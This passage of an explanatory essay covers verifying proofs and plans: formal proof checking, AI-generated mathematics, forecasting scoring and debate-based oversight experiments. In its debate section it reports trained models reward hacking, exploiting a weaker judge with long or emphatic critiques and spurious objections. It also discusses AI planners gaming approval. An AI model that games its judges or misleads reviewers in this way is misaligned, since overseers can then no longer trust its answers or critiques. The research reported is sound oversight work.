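The Flyspeck proof was itself done in parts. The team used the program Isabelle to classify the possible arrangements and another program, HOL Light, for most of the rest. They had to make sure that the statement proved in Isabelle matched the one assumed in HOL Light.

### What a proof assistant checks

Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, each statement is a type, a precise description of what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. A small part of the program called the kernel uses fixed rules to check that the object has that type. For example, no object has the type that states 5,010 is divisible by 4, so the kernel rejects any attempted proof.

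Readers therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a person, a search program or a language model. They still have to trust the kernel and confirm that the proof uses only accepted axioms and leaves no gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but it records that the result depends on a "sorry".

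People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about that operation when they meant ordinary subtraction.

Specialists make such mistakes too. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements, without solutions, of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Its maintainers list the faults that they and others have found in the statements, including these.

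| Problem | Fault in the formal version | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge conjecture | The geometric objects it described had no complex points | The conjecture was true for the trivial reason that it was about nothing |
| P versus NP | The encoding put every yes-or-no problem in NP | P ≠ NP became easy to prove, since no algorithm solves some of those problems |
| Navier–Stokes | One version joined the four official alternatives with "or" | The statement could be proved without any fluid dynamics |
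| Yang–Mills | The formal theory had no real connection to Yang–Mills theory | A two-dimensional toy model satisfied the part about existence |

A proof of any of these faulty statements would have passed the kernel. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found the fault in the Hodge statement and proved in Lean that the statement was empty. The maintainers now ask anyone who changes a statement to include a test showing that it isn't trivially true or false.

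### Machine-written proofs in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems set by experts. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In August, the company released ten more results, on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) counts 249 pages and a Lean proof for each result. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that its staff had helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

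The Navier–Stokes claim followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can, since a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

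Those 17 hours show how much faster formal checking has become since Flyspeck, which took more than a decade. Cook (2026) drew attention to the change in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* and recalled how excruciatingly tedious such work had been until very recently. Readers of the Lean proof don't need to trust any of the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while solving the problem.

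Someone still has to read the statement. It must require the force to be smooth, for instance. Without that condition, anyone could describe a flow that speeds up without limit and then define the force as whatever makes the equations balance. A Lean proof of that weaker statement would be valid but irrelevant to the prize problem.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two weeks later, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved. TVP World's *OpenAI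 claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers a prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which form 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result.

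About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository's own figure, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no Lean proof. Zvi pointed out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers belonged to a cluster with no Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes.

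These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the collection, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI told reporters that it had found the problems in an internal audit. Nobody could have read the whole collection in a day, and the outside findings come mostly from mathematicians who looked at papers in their own fields. Buzzard went through thirty on number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

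Even experts could not follow some of the papers. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the results. Its answer called at least one of the best-known ones a "serious hallucination" and advised a complete expert audit. Lee quotes no specific error from the answer, and without one a judge can't tell whether the model is a good critic or simply flags any surprising claim.

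### From proofs to plans

All four of the older cases are famous because checking went badly or took unusually long. Journals referee thousands of ordinary proofs without such trouble, so the cases show how review by parts can fail but not how often it does. As far as anyone knows, the mathematicians believed their own proofs, so the cases also provide no evidence about how well referees would catch a deliberately hidden flaw.

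These cases show that large reviews can fail even when every step is an entailment. The classification of finite simple groups lacked a part that many people assumed was finished. The referees of the Kepler proof ran out of energy, and Mochizuki's critics couldn't agree with him on what the disputed step meant. A reviewer of the hospital's plan could meet all three problems before considering any effect on the wards. The hospital also has to decide by Friday, while the Kepler referees had four years and could still decline to certify the proof.

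The repairs are a less reliable guide to checking plans. Wiles could replace a faulty construction and keep most of his other chapters, because the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem never depended on his proof. The quasithin gap stayed open for two decades and did little harm to anyone outside mathematics. But if the hospital discovers on Sunday that the copy was faulty, some of the records may already be gone. Aschbacher trusts a proof that certainly contains errors because people can fix them later, and that reasoning applies to a plan only while its steps can still be reversed.

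Formal checking doesn't carry over easily to plans either. A reader of the Navier–Stokes proof has to compare one formal statement and its definitions with the official problem, however long the proof is. A computer could check the hospital's plan, but people would have to compare the description of every step with the real machines, and that work grows with the plan. A kernel would have accepted the planners' description even though it left out the pharmacy's logins.

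A correct verdict that nobody understands is also less useful for a plan than for a proof. Mathematicians can rely on the Navier–Stokes theorem now and work out later why it is true. But if a ward's computers fail on Saturday, the technicians have to change the plan while carrying it out. To do that safely, they need to know which facts the remaining steps depend on, and they can't learn that from a certificate that the original plan was correct.

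## Forecasting records: when the smallest checks are predictions

Even a certificate for the hospital's plan would depend on events that haven't happened yet. Suppose Alice splits "Switch the wards" into four leaves:

- Every ward has a working terminal.
- The new system can take 500 orders an hour.
- Every nurse on the weekend rota has finished the training.
- Ward staff will enter orders without delay.

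On Thursday, a technician can visit the wards, run a load test and read the training records, but nobody can check the last leaf until Saturday. Alice could split that leaf by ward or by hour, but each part would still be a prediction. She could make the prediction precise, for example by predicting that 95% of orders will reach the pharmacy within ten minutes. Everyone could then agree afterwards on whether it came true, but on Thursday the judge can only estimate how likely that is.

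### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are calibrated if about 90% of the events they give a 90% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make them useful. If a quarter of a hospital's wards have delays when they change systems, a forecaster who says 25% for every ward is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the hospital where to send extra staff.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A calibrated forecaster who says 25% for every ward averages 0.1875, while one who says 5% for three quarters of the wards and 85% for the rest averages 0.0675.

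If an event has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on f, and it is smallest when f = p, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate, because winning a debate is not a proper scoring rule. In Barnes and Christiano's example, an honest debater gives a claim its correct probability of 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time.

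Barnes and Christiano instead train debaters to maximise their expected score under a rule based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to what happened. The exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09 per claim. The Brier score is also proper, but it would penalise the same exaggeration by only 0.0004 on average, so it is a poor choice when the difference between a 2% risk and a 0.01% risk matters. Even with the logarithmic rule, there is a 36% chance that 50 such claims all come true and the exaggerator finishes ahead.

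A scoring rule also needs an outcome, which the judge can supply immediately if the leaf is simple enough. For the wards, the organisers could wait until Saturday for the outcome, but that means carrying out the plan. They could instead score the players against the judge's own estimate, which would reward them for persuading the judge. They also can't repeat Saturday to get the many samples that doubly-efficient debate requires.

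### Twenty leaves at 97%

Suppose the hospital has a good forecast for each of its twenty wards, and each ward has a 97% chance of coping. The chance that all twenty cope could still be anywhere from 40% to 97%. It is 97% if the wards always fail together, 54% if they fail independently, and 40% if no two fail at the same time, because the twenty 3% risks then add up to 60%.

Barnes and Christiano's protocol deals with this by conditioning each answer on the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a network fault that stops every ward, and each ward also has about a 1% chance of failing independently. The first ward has a 97% chance of coping. If it copes, the network must be working, so the chance rises to 99% for the second ward and each later one. Multiplying the twenty probabilities gives an 80% chance that every ward copes.

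This works only if the debaters know how the leaves depend on each other. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 1,000 questions about future events. Half of the questions paired two events and asked for the probability of each combination. The models did significantly worse on these pairs than on single events. Across both kinds of question, the best model had a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better), while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.076. The superforecasters had forecast only the single events, so *ForecastBench* calculated their forecasts for the pairs by multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent. People who considered the connections would probably have done even better.

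Those models are now old, but current ones still differ in coherence, or how consistent their probabilities are with one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. In the hospital example, this law requires the overall chance of a delay to equal the average of its chances with full and short staffing, weighted by how likely each staffing level is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Where a model's answers were persistently incoherent, they were also more likely to be wrong, so a judge could treat incoherence as a warning sign.

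### Plans that nobody carries out

If Bob says there is a 40% chance that the wards will fall badly behind and the judge rejects the plan, nobody will know whether he was right. If Alice is too optimistic and the judge approves the plan, the hospital finds out on Saturday. Scoring forecasts by their outcomes therefore corrects false reassurance but not false alarms. A judge who learns from these scores could keep rejecting a good kind of plan forever.

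Approved plans are also a biased sample. Suppose two suppliers would each cost the hospital £100,000, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be £20,000 too high or £20,000 too low. If the hospital picks the lower estimate, the chosen estimate averages £90,000, because at least one of the two is too low three times in four. The hospital overspends by £10,000 on average, although neither supplier is biased.

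In a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using betting markets to choose policies, suggested a partial remedy of randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. These rejections would show what happens without a change, but not what would have happened under the plans that reviewers turned down. To find that out, the hospital would have to carry out some plans that its judge thinks are unsafe.

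A judge can at least test whether forecasts are consistent without waiting for outcomes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did this with forecasts of stock returns several years ahead. The same test would work on a rejected plan, but it can't show that a consistent forecast is correct. Bob's 40% chance of failure is consistent with a 60% chance of success, whatever the real risk is.

### "If we act" and "given that we act"

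Suppose the hospital's managers will decide on Friday night whether to switch the wards, after they find out how many staff are available.

| Staffing | How often | Chance that managers switch | Chance of delays if they switch | Chance of delays if they postpone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Short | 50% | 10% | 35% | 20% |

Switching makes delays more likely in both rows. But 90% of the weekends when managers switch are fully staffed, so the chance of delays when they switch is 8%. Most weekends when they postpone are short-staffed, so the chance of delays when they postpone is 18%. A judge who compares these two correct forecasts would conclude that switching prevents delays. Whatever the staffing, if the managers always switched, the overall risk would be 20%, compared with 11% if they always postponed.

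Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* draws the same distinction for betting markets. Decision makers want to know what each option would cause, but a market in which bets count only if an option is chosen estimates what will happen given that it is chosen. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this to the lower death rate among people with high vitamin D. Those people also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, so their lower death rate doesn't show what taking vitamin D would do.

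Hanson thinks the problem can be fixed. Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recommends letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before it happens so that traders needn't worry about what the decision-makers might learn later. It says basing bets on randomly made decisions would also work. The hospital could tell its forecasters the staffing level, or ask about the two rows separately. Either would work if staffing is the only thing the managers will learn before deciding.

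The review itself causes a similar bias. A plan that survives Bob's criticism is more likely to be sound than one he hasn't read. If Alice forecasts on Wednesday that her plan has a 95% chance of working *given that the judge approves it*, she is already assuming that Thursday's review will go well, so the judge shouldn't use the 95% as evidence that the plan would work.

AI systems may be less reliable on conditional questions than on ordinary forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. One approach to causal questions is to have an AI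 forecast every combination of the relevant facts, which means 1,024 branches for ten yes-or-no facts. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

### Tournaments and large projects

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on how well people predict events. Entrants answer precise questions with probabilities, which organisers score once the outcomes are known. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of such forecasters by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

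Skill can therefore extend the useful range of a forecast, but its accuracy still falls as it reaches further ahead. This matters more for longer plans. The hospital needs forecasts for three days, while a plan to build a factory needs them for several years, and its later steps depend on the results of the earlier ones. Some fields also have a natural limit. For example, chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts no better than chance after about 15 days.

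People who forecast their own projects have a stake in the outcome, which tournament entrants usually lack, and their record is much worse. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine projects out of ten. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved over 70 years.

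The projects in that study had all gone ahead, so choosing the plans with the lowest estimates could explain part of the overrun, as it did for the hospital's two suppliers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues blamed promoters who deliberately misrepresented their projects to get approval. If they are right, training AI planners to win approval could have the same effect, unless the planners' reward also depends on how the plan turns out.

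*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, covers a much larger collection of more than 16,000 projects. Of these, 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Computer projects went over budget by 73% on average, largely because the 18% that overran by at least half did so by 447% on average. The hospital's records move is a computer project. Its managers could start from how often similar moves have failed and then adjust for what is different about theirs, a method called reference class forecasting. They could do this without thinking of the pharmacy's logins, because the record of past projects includes failures that nobody had expected.

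### AI systems and expert forecasters

In the 2024 ForecastBench comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generated the others from data series, such as the monthly number of protests in a country. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but their published results covered only the first 180 days.

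The lead that superforecasters had then has since narrowed or disappeared.

| When | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ForecastBench | Brier score of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Four quarterly Metaculus comparisons between a team of expert forecasters and a team of the best bots | Experts ahead each time, by 8.9 to 20.0 points |
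| October 2025 | ForecastBench, adjusted for difficulty | 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5 |
| July 2026 | ForecastBench | Several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |
| September 2026 | Metaculus Cup, open to people and AI systems | AI systems first, second and fifth |

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises results from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The smallest of the experts' four leads over AI could have been due to chance. As of May 2026, the experts were still ahead of every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

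The July result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks the question into sub-questions and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. It planned to run a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

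Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of this race stopped two years ago. It also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although Karger and colleagues describe a group stage in which the forecasters saw each other's forecasts and discussed the questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But *The copier line* (2026) also faults the comparison because the superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions yet counts as much in the overall result as their score on 521 data questions.

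The Metaculus Cup was a live contest, but it covered only four months, and its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, calls such successes "exhibition results". There is good evidence that the best AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters on short-term public questions, but it is still unclear whether they can match a team of the best human forecasters who discuss and update their forecasts.

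### How a step in a new plan differs from a tournament question

Tournament questions are mostly about public events, such as elections, prices and conflicts, with long histories and extensive news coverage. Many also have a market price. In 2024, the best ForecastBench model with access to the crowd's forecasts scored 0.122, and the best without them scored 0.136 (lower is better). Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model predicting whether nurses on Ward 6 will enter orders on time would have no market price to use.

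A planner can split its plan in a way that exploits a particular forecaster's mistakes, whereas people who pick tournament questions usually don't try to do this. If the planner knows that judges are too optimistic about how fast staff adapt to new software, it can build a plan that relies on staff adapting quickly. A forecaster who is well calibrated over thousands of tournament questions could then be badly calibrated on this plan.

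Novelty is also a problem for methods based on past cases. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, and in September OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes. One such surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they could all come from a single mistake about how fast AI would improve.

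AI forecasters can already assess a real plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one about a philanthropic project to end colds and similar infections. After about five minutes, it gave a 7% chance that infections in the United States would halve by 2040, because several things would all have to go right, including the biology, the project's timetable and public adoption. Its answer included the caveat that the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even a success might be hard to confirm. Nobody can score the forecast for years, but a reviewer can check the timetable now, and the planners could start counting colds.

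### Which leaves need a forecast

Arguments can have uncertain leaves too. Barnes and Christiano introduced their scoring rule for debates about physics because debaters are often unsure of a fact or of what follows from it. Similarly, a review of a drug may depend on a study that nobody can be sure is sound.

But any flaw in the study already exists, and a judge who doubts the study can ask for its data before deciding. No record available on Thursday shows how quickly the nurses will work on Saturday, so the judge can only collect evidence to improve the forecast.

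That evidence can be quite good. Three of Alice's four leaves needed no forecast of how staff would behave, and the hospital could get better evidence for the fourth by having twenty nurses enter invented orders on a test system. If 19 of them keep up, the judge learns something about the software and the training, but not how the same nurses would manage with patients waiting. The hospital could learn more by switching one ward first, but that means carrying out part of the plan.

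## Controlled experiments: people and models as reviewers

Somebody has to approve or reject the plan on Thursday, whatever evidence the hospital collects. Researchers have tested how well people and models make such decisions, mostly with arguments and more recently with plans.

### Debates about questions with known answers

Most debate experiments since 2023 compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a passage the judges couldn't read, and they did better with two debaters than with one consultant. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden passage, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently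 do better than judges who answered the question on their own.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history and reports a larger test without hidden passages. The researchers recruited 507 people and gave each two statements about an unfamiliar technology, one true and one false. In one pair, a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was either on a commercial flight or on a test flight. People chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

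Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and judged alone. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The first change was statistically significant, but the debate group started well below 50%, so even random guessing would have improved its score. The two groups ended nine points apart, and the percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain that gap. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

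Models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that weak judges may need a different format. In that study, two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The format might also suit plans, since the two sides could agree on a change to the plan.

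### Training the debaters

A judge who copes with untrained debaters may do worse once they are trained to win, but the early evidence was encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters were trained, while training consultants produced no such gain.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether training also produces better answers. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model gives eight verdicts on whether her answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

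When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and Alice's peak without Bob.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a blog post with the same title, that within this limit he pointed out real mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They accept that Bob may lie, since only Alice's first answer is kept for use, but they worry that the word limit could also stop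 him from explaining a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's answers became more accurate while Bob increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The two studies differ on whether debate training reduces or increases exploitation overall, but in both, Bob learned to win with bad arguments.

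This could be a bigger problem for plans. A false objection to a maths solution names a line that the judge can check. If Bob trained on plans, he could learn to claim that some unforeseen side effect will ruin the weekend, which Alice couldn't refute.

### Choosing between two plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), Balepur, Shu and colleagues asked 126 people to answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. For example, a plan for finding out where the first tsar was born might begin with "Find the first tsar". People said which plan they thought would help them more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random, using a calculator or a search tool.

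This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. A plan counted as the more helpful of its pair if people answered more accurately and quickly with it, after adjusting for differences in skill. Random guessing would pick the more helpful plan half the time.

| How the plan was chosen | Correct for maths | Correct for trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users, from reading both plans | 52.0% | 55.7% |
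| GPT-4o, from reading both plans | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models, which score text by how much people should like it | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| A GPT-4o agent, from carrying out both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

People did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they hadn't, so they weren't simply choosing what suited them personally. Both people and models tended to prefer plans that repeated words from the trivia question, and people also liked short plans.

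Balepur and colleagues went through all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one, the question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan to look this up with a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches and worked every time. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most failed because correct steps were carried out badly, so checking each step for correctness would have missed these failures.

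People might still be able to recognise a disastrous plan despite the low scores, because many of the plans were sound and people often had to choose between two that would work. Each plan was also tried only about seven times on average, so some of the "more helpful" labels are probably wrong, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. In one respect, though, the task was easier than reviewing the hospital's plan, because the plans' steps only involved looking things up or doing calculations, like those in the review of caffeine studies.

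### Reviewing an agent's plan, then its actions

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied plans whose steps did change something, although only in a simulation. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the six plans had flaws. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

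All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, trust was 87% for both flawed and correct plans, as calculated from the published figures. People's confidence was also only weakly correlated with the quality of the plan (0.14).

That comparison makes people look somewhat worse than they were. Experts had rated the plans, but their ratings didn't always predict whether the agent would succeed. The credit card plan had a flaw, yet the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help. The plan for a holiday in Japan was rated perfect, so anyone who distrusted it was counted as wrong, but without help it succeeded only 6% of the time because the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

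Letting people edit the plans helped with one flawed plan but made the correct ones worse. The flawed plan, for a currency task, put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, editing raised the success rate only from 0% to between 10% and 13%. Edits lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

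Reviewing actions one at a time made a clear difference only for the holiday in Japan, where success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. More than three quarters of these reviewers still got a wrong result, although they had the request and the chosen itinerary in front of them. The agent is now very old, and a current one would make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing those that remain.

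### Models as reviewers of plans and agents

Language models could do some of this checking, but older ones did poorly on basic questions about plans. Armony and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lal and colleagues in which models were hardly better than chance at identifying which of two actions had to come first. Their answers also changed when the researchers swapped steps whose order didn't matter. Models scored below 60% on most of the questions in a separate, open-ended planning set from 2025.

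A benchmark from October 2026 tests much newer models on a related job, finding the decisions in an agent's work that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built it from three sets of 100 software tasks:

- In the first set, they deleted several requirements from the task description. The model has to notice which choices in the finished code the description no longer covers.
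- In the second, they planted five changes in each program. Every change breaks a documented behaviour but still passes the existing tests. One program, for example, gives credit for answers with a similar meaning when it should require an exact match.
- In the third, they took real conversations between users and coding agents and cut them off just before the user objected to something. The model has to predict which decision the user needed to check.

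Among the eight models tested, the best score for explaining what had changed was 0.69 out of 1 on the planted changes, and the best score for identifying the decision was 0.51 on the real conversations. A tool that groups related pieces of evidence before the model reads them raised these best scores to 0.73 and 0.52. Longer conversations were harder. Without the tool, three of the models found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest conversations but in only 42% of the longest.

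The third set treats a user's objection as the correct answer, although users may object to something minor and miss something serious. People checked the answers for all three sets, but Sun and colleagues didn't test people as reviewers. All the material was work that an agent had already done, so it differs from the hospital's plan, which a model reviewing it on Thursday would have to judge without any finished code or record of actions to read.

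### Why the results can't be compared

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People, and several models | Two statements about a technology | The true statement |
| Kenton and colleagues | A weaker model | A maths solution and a critique | The known answer |
| Balepur and colleagues | People, GPT-4o and six reward models | Two plans for answering a question | The plan that helped people more |
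| He and colleagues | People | An agent's plan, then its actions | Experts' rating of the plan, then the right result |
| Sun and colleagues | Eight models | Code, or a record of an agent's work | A deleted requirement, a planted change or a user's later objection |

People scored 57.6% on statements about technology and 52.0% on plans for maths questions. This doesn't show that plans are harder to judge, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their subjects and the size of the differences people had to notice. None of the experiments gave the same reviewers matching arguments and plans with planted flaws.

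Debate researchers have started with tasks other than planning because the answers are easier to check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* names experimental plans and long-running agent work as the harder cases that ultimately matter, but it tests code and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of debaters and judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also limits its question to subjects with verifiable answers. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* does the same, using reasoning tasks over long texts for what it describes as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate.

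### An experiment that would compare them

Plans can have verifiable answers too if researchers can run them repeatedly from the same starting point. A matched experiment could use a small copy of a hospital's records system that resets in seconds.

1. Researchers write a set of plans for moving the records and run each one many times to find out whether it works.
2. For each plan, they write an argument that an identical move, already finished, lost no records and disrupted no department. The argument has the same number of parts as the plan and uses the same vocabulary, and it comes with the logs of the move.
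3. They leave half of the pairs sound and plant one flaw in each of the others. It can be a wrong detail in one step, two steps that clash, or a side effect that neither text mentions.
4. Each reviewer judges some arguments and some plans, but never both halves of a pair. Some reviewers read everything, some read a single part, and some follow a debate.
5. Reviewers give a probability that there is a flaw and say where they think it is. Before each debate, the debaters privately answer the same questions.

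The early copying in the hospital's plan shows how a pair would work. In the plan, copying will start on Friday and entries will stop on Saturday, and in the argument, both have already happened. The two versions contain the same clash, but a reviewer of the argument can look in the logs for a missing record, while a reviewer of the plan has to work out that a record will go missing.

Some reviewers should also get a third version, in which the plan states what should be true after every step. This would test the claim that writing out these states makes a plan as easy to check as an argument. The sound pairs are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw. Telling a 70% detection rate from a 60% one takes about 350 judgements of flawed arguments and 350 of flawed plans, and more if each reviewer's answers are correlated.

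| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch flaws equally often in arguments and plans | Findings about arguments probably carry over to plans |
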